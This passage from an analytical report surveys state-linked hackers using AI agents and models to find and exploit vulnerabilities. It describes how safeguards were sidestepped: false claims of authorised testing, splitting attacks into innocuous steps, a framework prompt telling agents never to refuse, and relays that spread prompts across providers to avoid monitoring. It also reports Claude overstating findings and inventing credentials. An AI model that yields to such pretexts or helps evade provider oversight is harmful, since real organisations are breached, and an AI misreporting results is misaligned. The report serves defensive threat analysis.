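| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 |

The researchers scored each flaw by its severity and by how hard it was to find and exploit. ARTEMIS with several models came second, behind one professional. It cost $59 an hour, close to the study's figure of $60 for a human tester. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but ranked lower.

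The agents made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK", the usual signal that a web page has loaded, but the page was the login form again. ARTEMIS also struggled with tasks that required clicking around a screen, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open the page.

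When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. Better models would probably help, and the models in the study are more than a year old.

Claude Code and MAPTA found nothing because they refused the task, but ARTEMIS didn't refuse when running on the same models. So the harness and its instructions can determine whether a model's safeguards have any effect. Incalmo had a different problem and got stuck while surveying the network.

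In a laboratory, Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the next best system did so in 3. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) summarises a review of 111 studies that includes this result. The reviewers found that agents could often handle a single stage of an attack but lost track of passwords, machines and permissions between stages. On one benchmark, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. Most failures to move from one machine to another came from outdated information, a problem that a memory like Graphiti is supposed to solve.

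The reviewers also warn against letting the same model both carry out an action and judge whether it worked. Strix uses a second agent to check the first one's work, which fits this advice if the second agent doesn't simply accept the first one's conclusions.

Even the university test was easier than attacking a defended company. The IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, and every participant started with a student account. An attacker targeting a Japanese technology firm would have neither advantage. The published scores are therefore a fair measure of whether an agent can find a flaw, but they hardly show whether it can do so before defenders block it.

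### OpenClaw, OneClaw and the use of test systems

An AI agent can fail to break into a real system even when nobody is defending it. In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker had DeepSeek, a Chinese model, choose and launch attacks through an open-source framework called Hermes Agent. The model picked a published exploit for Langflow, a program for building AI tools, and found one server running a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it needed a setting that the server lacked. The model then switched to another product and found three vulnerable servers. One had suitable web forms, but all the forms required a login. These attacks compromised nobody, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026), although the hacker had some success with manual attacks.

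The hackers in the May report may have wanted to find such problems in advance. GTIG says they experimented with OpenClaw and OneClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent with broad access to its user's computer, and people extend it with skills, much as they do Claude Code. GTIG describes OneClaw only as another agentic tool and doesn't name the hackers.

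On a test system, an agent can try an exploit a hundred times without alerting a victim, reading the error message after each failure and changing the code. But a standard practice target always has the flaw in a usable form, while a real system may not. To learn whether the Langflow exploit would work elsewhere, a hacker would have to test it on several copies of the program with different settings. GTIG does not say how closely the hackers' test systems resembled their targets.

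### Two Chinese groups building their own tools

By September, Chinese groups were also trying to build such systems themselves. *From Prompting to Autonomy*, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) AI report for that quarter, covers two cases. One group used Gemini to design an automated penetration-testing framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act. The plans included scanning for open network ports and identifying the services running on them. The group got no further than trying to build it, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, and GTIG disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

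It is unclear why a group would design a framework when it could download Hexstrike. It may have avoided a public tool because defenders can study one and learn to recognise its traffic. It may also have wanted a framework that fitted its existing malware and servers.

The second group worked on a pipeline for breaking into systems and operating inside them afterwards. The group used a program called CC Switch to prompt Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, which wrote exploit scripts and deceptive emails and fixed errors. It probed web applications with Burp Suite, a standard tool for professional security testers, and ran exploits through an open-source framework called Phalanx. Once inside, it used Shai-Hulud to control machines and collect passwords.

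Using models from three companies lets the hackers try another model if one refuses a request, and each company sees only the hackers' exchanges with its own model.

Help Net Security quotes GTIG as saying it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets. People still played important roles in these operations. BASIN CASTLE, the group formerly called TEMP.Hex, used language models to research targets and solve problems during an intrusion, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*.

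### Spies and noisy tools

GTIG's next report, on 16 November, described suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with open-source frameworks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* lists HexStrike AI, ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI among the frameworks attackers were using. GTIG also found a China-linked group building its own framework, probably for espionage. This could be the group that asked Gemini for a design, but Help Net Security doesn't connect them.

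Hackers used Cairn against the American aerospace sector, and somebody used a platform based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October, according to *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* by the Colombian broadcaster NTN24. NTN24 does not attribute either campaign to China.

GTIG says these tools "trade stealth for velocity". A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 is an example. It used ARTEX to try common passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts, causing more than 151,000 failed logins, with as many as 2,900 in a minute. It also went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Almost any monitoring system should detect that many failures, but someone has to respond within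 those three hours.

Spies have more reason than criminals to dislike this trade-off, as Hultquist had already suggested. Google's *The evolving role of the red team in the era of agentic security* points out that a noisy mistake could expose spies' expensive tools or make them lose access they had worked hard to get. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies can tolerate losing access to most of them.

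The argument is reasonable, but by November it applied to fewer and fewer state groups. Microsoft had seen several Chinese and North Korean groups adopt ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, known for breaking into American phone companies, and Onyx Sleet, Microsoft's name for Andariel. The hackers behind APT45's thousands of prompts may therefore be among ARTEX's users. Perhaps these groups use agents on targets they don't mind losing and keep their best people and exploits for the others, or they may have found that many victims don't notice the noise.

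Some evidence supports the second explanation. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, studied 25 operations that a customised version of Cairn ran against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the operations were Chinese intelligence gathering and thinks one person or a small team was behind all of them.

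The operators used the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek and described every job as an authorised security test, a pretext like the one APT31 had used with Gemini. Neither model refused. The agents got in through familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords, missing login checks and old CVEs. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity.

In another case, on 8 September, a Chinese-nexus operator gave Cairn a list of internet addresses at universities in East Asia and told it to take control of the machines. Amazon's security researchers found the operator's Cairn server open to the internet, which let them follow the attack. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours trying to break into a poorly protected database server, without success. They collected some 80 usernames from staff directories and research papers and tried more than 30,000 combinations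 of names and passwords, which also failed.

The agents then turned to an open-source medical imaging application on the network and found a vulnerability that nobody had reported. They went from surveying the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes, and later took full control of it. According to Help Net Security, Amazon says no human told the agents what to try during this. The operator then directed them to machines running the same software at a second university.

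The agents had found a zero-day and used it against a real victim. GTIG did not report in May that any Chinese or North Korean group had done this. Amazon links the operator to China but, according to Help Net Security, does not name a state group. The flaw was also fairly simple, since the application trusted the name of an uploaded file. Specialised research software probably receives much less scrutiny than a popular router, so the case doesn't show that the same agents could have found the flaws UNC2814 was looking for in TP-Link's firmware.

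## UNC6201 and UNC5673: getting accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models

Hackers who want to use one of the best language models in an agent framework usually need an account with the company that runs the model, and agents can use up an account's allowance quickly. Help Net Security quotes GTIG as calling the cost of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers" for hackers who want to use AI. GTIG's May report describes two Chinese clusters, UNC6201 and UNC5673, that were looking for ways around this barrier.

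### Who the two clusters are

UNC6201 had been exploiting a zero-day for well over a year before Google reported the group's interest in AI accounts. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026), in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, traced the attacks back to at least mid-2024. The flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, was in Dell RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, which companies use to restore their systems after a failure. Dell had shipped the product with a fixed administrator password, and anyone who knew it could log in over the network, upload a program and take complete control.

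Ukhanov and colleagues do not say how UNC6201 learned the password, and they don't mention AI. A person could have found it by reading the product's configuration files, and a language model probably could have too. But UNC6201 evidently knew about the flaw by 2024, so the account-gathering that Google reported two years later is unlikely to explain how the group found it.

UNC6201 has much in common with UNC5221, a cluster that many analysts equate with the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, but GTIG does not currently treat the two as the same.

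UNC5673 has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. GTIG reports "notable overlaps" with TEMP.Hex, the group that used Gemini to collect information on people in Pakistan. TEMP.Hex is better known as Mustang Panda (The Hacker News, 2026). GTIG doesn't say whether the overlap consists of servers, malware or people. It has kept the two labels separate, so what is known about TEMP.Hex may not be true of UNC5673.

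### What Google saw

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) observed UNC6201 trying to use a script from GitHub that registers premium accounts with AI services and immediately cancels them. The script allegedly automates the entire sign-up, including CAPTCHAs and text-message confirmation codes.

GTIG does not explain why the script cancels the accounts immediately. The likely reason is that a cancelled subscription often keeps working until the free trial or paid month ends, so the user gets some premium access without a further bill. This would fit GTIG's general remark that hackers subsidise their operations through "trial abuse".

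UNC5673 registered accounts and also used two relay programs that anyone can download. A relay takes requests from a group of users, forwards them to AI companies through one of several accounts, and returns the answers. One of UNC5673's relays could combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

### Why hackers share accounts

If ten hackers each needed about a fifth of what a $100 monthly subscription allows, separate accounts would cost them $1,000 a month, and most of the capacity would go unused. They could share two accounts for $200, though they would probably want a third for busy days.

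Sharing accounts also hides the patterns across many prompts that a provider has to watch for. If one of the ten hackers studied Papershelf from her own account, the provider could see her ask how the program checks permissions, then why the preview page behaves differently, then how to save thousands of documents quickly, which together look like preparation for a theft.

A relay can spread one hacker's questions across accounts at three companies. Each company then sees only part of the hacker's work, mixed with colleagues' requests to translate an email or fix a script, so a person reviewing any one account might see only what looks like ordinary office use.

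Account bans also do less damage to a group with several accounts, because it can keep working with the others and register a replacement.

### Access to a model and what hackers do with it

GTIG does not report any questions that either cluster asked through these accounts. It also doesn't say which company's accounts UNC6201 wanted, or whether the script worked. UNC5673 may have used its relays to look for software flaws, but it may equally have used them to write deceptive emails or, like TEMP.Hex, to research people. GTIG discusses these accounts separately from vulnerability research in the May report and does not connect the two.

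The relays affect how much weight to give Google's other observations. If UNC5673 divided its questions equally among Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, Google would miss two thirds of them even if it recognised every Gemini account.

Relay programs also have many ordinary users, such as programmers who manage their accounts for several models in one place. GTIG's list of these tools gives the normal purpose of each before describing its abuse. In March 2026, criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, in an attack that could have exposed its users' AI credentials. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* covers similar thefts from users of One API and New API, which are popular in countries that censor AI. A relay's user could therefore be a spy, a software company, or a student whose government blocks foreign chatbots.

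Few people have an honest reason to bypass sign-up checks automatically and open premium accounts in bulk. UNC6201's attempt to do so with the registration script is therefore better evidence of bad intent than UNC5673's choice of relay, even though the attempt may have failed.

### Bans, shared infrastructure and regional rules

Google usually responds by closing accounts, and ynet reported that it did so again in the cases GTIG described in September. But if the hackers register accounts automatically, a ban may delay them by only a few minutes. Companies could ask every customer for identification, as OpenAI already does for its most capable security models, but this would also burden millions of people who want help with homework or a spreadsheet.

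GTIG suggests that AI companies also analyse the network infrastructure associated with relays. Shared accounts all depend on the same relay, so a company that recognises it may be able to find the whole pool at once, and one careless member can expose the others. Use of a relay is a good reason to look more closely at an account, but a company that banned every relay would lose many legitimate customers.

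Regional restrictions exclude customers regardless of what they ask the model. In 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions from customers in China to companies under Chinese control elsewhere, so a Chinese firm can no longer get Claude legitimately by opening an office in another country. This is a sensible way to deal with companies that disclose their owners, but a spy can avoid it by registering under a false name.

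Checking a user's location doesn't solve this problem. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage cluster, UNC6508, that got a Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk and reached it only through American internet addresses. The same methods would presumably work for an AI service.

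Hackers can also take over a customer's account instead of opening their own. In one case, an intruder entered a company's cloud system with an access token left exposed on GitHub, then switched on AI services and requested higher limits for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. According to SecurityBrief US, the intruder wanted to keep unauthorised AI work running. To the provider, such requests appear to come from an established, paying customer. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges and describes underground markets for the stolen credentials. GTIG does not report that UNC6201 or UNC5673 used stolen accounts.

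### Holding back the strongest models

A company can also withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. It thought the model would be dangerous to governments and financial institutions in the wrong hands. Anthropic said Mythos had found zero-days in every major operating system and every popular web browser, according to RTVI's *Хакеры всего за три месяца превратили ИИ в оружие глобального масштаба*, a Russian summary of a Guardian story.

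Limiting a model to selected organisations is a much stronger control than a ban. UNC6201's script can't register an account for a model that has no public sign-up, and a relay has no accounts to share. The main remaining risk is that hackers might steal an account from an organisation that has access.

But withholding one model does not prevent hackers from using another to find software flaws. RTVI notes that the criminals in Google's May report were close to a mass attack using a model other than Mythos. GTIG doesn't believe they used Gemini either.

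Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that downloadable models are becoming good enough to defeat the purpose of restricted release. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren takes this warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep these abilities from malicious users.

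"Moot" is probably too strong. If Mythos finds a flaw in a browser several months before a downloadable model can, the browser's makers have time to release a patch. Attackers who later find the flaw with the downloadable model would then have only an n-day. Restricted release therefore makes most sense as a head start for defenders, and its value depends on how fast they use it.

### UNC6508 and models that need no account

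An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download them and run the model on a powerful enough computer. The developer doesn't see the prompts, has no account to close, and can't withdraw the copies people already have. Users can also retrain a copy to refuse less. Regional restrictions have little effect once the files are on a public website.

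The hackers still need computing power to run open-weight models. In September, GTIG reported that hackers it suspects to be UNC6508 had installed such models in cloud systems the group had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The victims thus supplied the computing power and paid for it.

UNC6508 broke into REDCap survey servers at North American medical research institutions. Whitsell and colleagues could not confirm how the group first got in, but they saw it looking for old, vulnerable versions that administrators had left running beside the current one. At one university, the group later reached an administrator's account and created an email rule named "Patroit" (sic). The rule secretly copied messages containing terms about military strategy, advanced technology and medical research to the group's Gmail address.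 GTIG has high confidence that UNC6508 ran that campaign, but only suspects the group's link to the open-weight models.

Published accounts of the September findings do not name the models or say what the hackers used them for. The hackers may have used them to look for vulnerabilities or to read stolen documents. Spelling mistakes in the email rule suggested to GTIG that a person had maintained the list of search terms by hand. Such a list misses any message that uses different words. A language model could sort a university's correspondence by meaning, and if it ran inside the victim's own cloud, the hackers wouldn't have to send the stolen messages to an American AI company.

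Running a model this way can still attract attention. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) recommends that organisations trace any sudden use of graphics processors to an approved project. This may be difficult at a university, where an extra job can go unnoticed among researchers' other large computing jobs. The victim and whoever monitored its cloud, rather than the AI company, now had the chance to detect the hackers. GTIG still found out about the models.

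By July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The United States seemed likely to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them, and China was reportedly considering export restrictions on its AI, including open-weight models. These measures could reduce the supply of new models to some users, but they would do little to stop a group like UNC6508, which could keep the copies it has and could presumably still get Chinese models at home.

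## The Chinese espionage campaign Anthropic found in 2025

Google can't see what hackers ask other companies' models, so those companies' reports are the best available check on its findings. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes spies who used Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities in real organisations' systems and then to break in through them. GTIG did not report in May 2026 that any Chinese or North Korean group had used a model to do both.

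### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It describes the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI, and is unrelated to Google's GTIG.

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but doesn't name the victims. It does not offer Claude in China, and it doesn't explain how the hackers got accounts.

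The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, much as APT31 told Gemini a few months later. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. These methods let them start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems.

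### How the hackers and Claude divided the work

GTG-1002 built its own agent framework around Claude Code. The framework used MCP to connect Claude to a web browser, code analysis tools and computers set up for penetration testing. It also kept records, so that an attack could continue over several days without anyone having to explain it to Claude again. Anthropic describes six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
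|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services, at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the step from testing to attack |
| 4. Collecting credentials | Gathered passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
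| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | No reported role |

The documentation made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic has some evidence that the hackers later passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### From a scan to a working exploit

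In the one example Anthropic gives of the third phase, Claude scanned a target and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server fetch an address they choose. Suppose Papershelf let people import a document from a web address. An outsider could enter the address of an internal page that only the office's machines can open, and Papershelf would fetch the page for them.

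Attackers can test for such a flaw by giving the server the address of a machine they control. If the server contacts that machine, the flaw is real, so the test doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic says Claude used such callbacks to check its exploit, then wrote a report for a human operator. After the operator read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and started mapping the systems inside. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

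Anthropic says Claude discovered the vulnerabilities by itself, but doesn't say whether they were already known. The flaw in the example could have been an n-day, or a mistake in the victim's own website, like the ones APT31 may have been looking for. Anthropic also says the hackers relied very little on advanced exploit development. The campaign is therefore evidence that a model can find a way into a particular organisation, but much weaker evidence that it can find zero-days in widely used products.

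### Passwords that did not work

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company doesn't say how often Claude was wrong.

Some of these errors are easy to catch, since a short program can try a password in a second. Noticing that a supposedly secret document is already public is harder, because someone who knows the subject has to read it, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

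### How much did Claude do by itself?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and people did the rest, but it does not explain how it measured this. In its two worked examples, people supplied about 1% to 14% of the combined working time. Either they did other work that the examples leave out, or Anthropic was measuring something other than time. The estimate also seems to exclude the effort of building the framework. If the hackers really had to validate every result, two to ten minutes looks short.

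Anthropic's main evidence for Claude's autonomy is speed. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. This proves that a program was sending them, but not who or what was making the decisions. A conventional scanner also works faster than any person, without making decisions. The hackers' framework managed the change from one phase to the next, so a fixed script may have determined the overall sequence while Claude supplied the steps within each phase. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both possibilities, since the company calls Claude an "orchestration system" in one paragraph and an "execution engine" inside a larger system in the next.

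It also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence about the fifth phase, but weak evidence about how Claude found vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic published no technical indicators for GTG-1002, such as internet addresses or domain names. Anthropic did notify affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but companies it didn't contact had no indicators to search for in their own records. Independent researchers also couldn't compare the indicators with those of groups they already track.

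Anthropic also did not publish its evidence for the attribution. When it announced the campaign on 13 November 2025, it said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic may be no less sure than before, since Google uses "suspected" for attributions it makes with high confidence. The newer report lists indicators for several other cases, which partly answers the objection but doesn't help anyone check the 2025 case.

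Another reason for doubt is that the hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which seems at odds with Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated". Anthropic gave a reasonable answer in its original report. It said that the way the hackers combined common tools was what mattered, and that less skilled groups could soon do the same. The later attacks with Cairn and ARTEX largely support this. Anthropic came to a similar view after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users differed from the rest more in how they organised the model's work than in their technical skill.

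Anthropic also wrote that the case probably reflected how hackers were using leading models in general. That prediction has held up less well, since GTIG's February report contained no comparable case with Gemini. The hackers may have preferred Claude Code for this work, or Google may have missed similar use of Gemini.

### GTG-10007 and its collection of exploits

The September 2026 report describes a case much closer to what Google saw in May. Anthropic found Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who had Claude search for zero-days around the clock. Anthropic calls the group GTG-10007.

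The group obtained firmware for network appliances, decrypted it with a skill written for the purpose, and unpacked it. Claude then examined the programs with a decompiler, calling it thousands of times, and suggested where there might be vulnerabilities. It drew on a knowledge base the group had built up over time, a more personal version of wooyun-legacy. Claude then wrote an exploit, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised the code until it worked. The group added the working exploit to its private collection.

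UNC2814 had asked Gemini for help with the first half of this process, and UNC795 had worked on a tool for something similar. GTIG reported no results from either, but Anthropic did report results for GTG-10007. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The stronger result came from separate research on a major security product, in which the hackers found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in their laboratory.

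The hackers also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic doesn't say whether they used their new exploits in these attempts or whether any attempt succeeded, so it is unclear whether a zero-day that Claude found has harmed anyone.

It is also unclear who the hackers worked for. Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students, although CyberScoop (2026) described the operation as run by Chinese undergraduates. One of the two had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about fifty organisations and automatically collected public material on the American military, which would interest an intelligence service. But its operators aimed their hands-on break-ins only at victims inside China, which is odd for foreign espionage.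 Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor. The operators might have been contractors, or talented students with several motives.

Anthropic thinks AI adds less risk by helping attackers develop exploits than by making every other stage of an attack faster and cheaper. None of the hacking cases in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft saw Chinese groups do

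OpenAI found Chinese hackers using its models for vulnerability research before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts connected to the infrastructure of two established groups, APT5 and APT15. The hackers used ChatGPT to summarise vulnerability reports and suggest ideas for exploits. One also researched how to automate penetration testing with a loop like Hexstrike's, in which a model would use the results of a network scan to write the next command. OpenAI doesn't say that the hacker got it to work.

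OpenAI concluded that its models had given these groups nothing they couldn't have found in public sources. The next edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reached the same conclusion about Chinese-language accounts connected with attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Those hackers mostly wanted phishing emails and help with their malware. They also asked how to install two open-source scanners, which is very different from discovering a flaw.

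These conclusions are more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's newer reports don't update these conclusions. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) deal with scams and influence operations, and OpenAI's June report covers Chinese influence operations aimed at American debates about AI.

Microsoft has more recent evidence but gives few details. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) covers the company's annual security report for July 2025 to June 2026, which says that some Chinese state hackers use AI to search for vulnerabilities or for tips on exploiting them. This agrees with GTIG, though a hacker searching for tips may only be asking about an old, publicly known vulnerability. In most of the campaigns Microsoft saw, people still chose the targets and carried out the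 most complex intrusions by hand.

Microsoft's figures on break-ins are at best weak evidence that state hackers are using AI to find vulnerabilities. Attackers got in through public-facing applications in 24% of the incidents its responders investigated, up from 15% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) says AI-assisted vulnerability discovery likely caused the increase. But the figures include criminals as well as spies, and they don't show how the attackers found the flaws. Phishing rose even faster, from 7% to 23%, so part of the change may come from the mix of cases that reached Microsoft.

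Three weeks after that report, Microsoft described Storm-0940's attacks with ARTEX. It saw no successful logins from the group's many password guesses, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The hackers had more success with application credentials stolen from ConnectWise, an IT company whose backup service already had access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. They used these credentials to try to get into the systems of more than 2,250 customers, mostly without success, according to Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026). The agents helped the group attempt more break-ins in less time. Neither article mentions a newly discovered software flaw.

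Other Chinese groups may come closer. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon used ARTEX to exploit web applications, among other things. Crystal Typhoon specialises in firewalls and other edge devices, so research like GTG-10007's would clearly be useful to it, but TechRadar doesn't say that the group has done any.

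### Less support for Google's findings on North Korea

Google's account of APT45 has much less outside support than its accounts of the Chinese cases. The nearest match is in Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI had seen a North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, use language models to research publicly reported vulnerabilities. One of these, a flaw in a Windows support tool, had received its CVE number in 2022. But Microsoft doesn't mention thousands of prompts, automation or tested exploits.

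The other evidence mostly concerns malware and fraud. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that users of Korean-language accounts had sought help with malware, password theft and phishing emails about cryptocurrency. Their behaviour fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who they were. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covered North Korean IT workers and an attempt to spread malware. The hacking cases in its September 2026 report include no North Korean group. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's annual report describes North Koreans using AI to invent job applicants, write malware and manage servers.

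This is consistent with GTIG's findings, because other companies would not have seen APT45's prompts if the group sent them to only one company's model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying in October 2025 that investigators get "just a glimpse" of hackers who use several models. Still, Google is the only source for the claim that APT45 has a large arsenal of exploits.

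Some of the work may be invisible to all four companies. The Chinese hackers in OpenAI's June 2025 report were already asking ChatGPT how to run DeepSeek on their own machines.

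## What the cases share, and how far the activity escalated in 2026

The table compares the main cases in which hackers used AI to look for vulnerabilities, exploit them, or get the accounts they needed to use the models.

| Actor | Linked to | Model | Task | Flaws | Automation | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT31 | China | Gemini | Plan tests against American targets | Not stated | Unclear; tried Hexstrike | None |
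| UNC795 | China | Gemini | Build a code auditing tool | Possibly unknown | Intended | None |
| UNC2814 | China | Gemini | Audit router firmware and OFTP programs | Unknown | Apparently ordinary prompts | None |
| Users of wooyun-legacy | Not stated | Not stated | Look for logic flaws | Possibly unknown | Unclear | None |
| APT45 | North Korea | Not stated | Analyse CVEs and check PoCs | Known | Thousands of prompts | A larger arsenal, in GTIG's view |
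| Users of Hexstrike and Strix | China (suspected) | Not stated | Probe two East Asian targets | Not stated | Agents | None |
| UNC6201 | China | Not stated | Register premium accounts | Not applicable | Sign-up script | Attempt only |
| UNC5673 | China | Gemini, Claude, OpenAI models | Pool accounts | Not applicable | Relay programs | Not stated |
| GTG-1002 | China | Claude | Break into about 30 organisations | Not stated | Agents, with human approval | A handful of break-ins |
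| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, no named sponsor | Claude | Find flaws in network appliances | Unknown | Agents around the clock | New flaws confirmed in a laboratory |
| Cairn operator found by Amazon | China | Not stated | Break into universities | Both | Agents with a one-line goal | A zero-day used on a real victim |
| exploit_agent operator | Russian-language traces | Several | Turn patches into attacks | Known | No human between patch and attack | Stolen data on the server, cause unproven |

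Google reported no result for most of its cases, while Anthropic and Amazon reported results for theirs. The hackers Google watched may have been less successful, but Google also seldom sees what hackers do with Gemini's answers. Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 from scanning to theft because Claude carried out the attacks, and Amazon could read the Cairn agents' output on the operator's exposed server.

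Several of these hackers told the model that they were testing security with permission. Cairn makes this easier because its standard prompts include an instruction never to refuse a task. Help Net Security reported that in the operations Unit 42 studied, each job also generated a file stating that the client had approved the work.

Most of the hackers also used free public software, which lets a group start cheaply but makes unrelated groups look alike. A shared tool is therefore poor evidence that two groups are cooperating.

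### Where Chinese and North Korean uses differ

The Chinese cases cover almost every kind of work in the table, including the search for unknown flaws, while the only North Korean row is about known flaws. Google's figures on zero-days seem to fit this difference. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributed at least 10 of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups and none to North Korea.

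But they had attributed five zero-days to North Korea the year before, so its hackers evidently can get them. The contrast also rests on two sentences about APT45, and may reflect what Google happened to see more than North Korean preferences. By November, Onyx Sleet, which is probably much the same group as APT45, had also started using ARTEX, as had several Chinese groups.

The difference in aims is better established. Chinese spies mainly want to stay in a network for a long time. North Korean hackers also need to earn money, so some, like MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, attack cryptocurrency companies.

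Charrier and colleagues saw more and more separate Chinese clusters exploiting the same flaw soon after its disclosure, which suggests that they share exploits. So if one group found a useful flaw with AI, others might soon have it too.

These groups use AI for more than finding software flaws. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, Google's November report describes Chinese groups using models to research targets and evaluate stolen data. In one case, they misused an AI provider's file storage to move data out of a victim's network.

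### Google's wording from February to November

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had not seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. In May, it described a transition to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". On 8 September, it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous pipelines in use against real targets. Ten weeks later, it said it had seen hackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted by Help Net Security.

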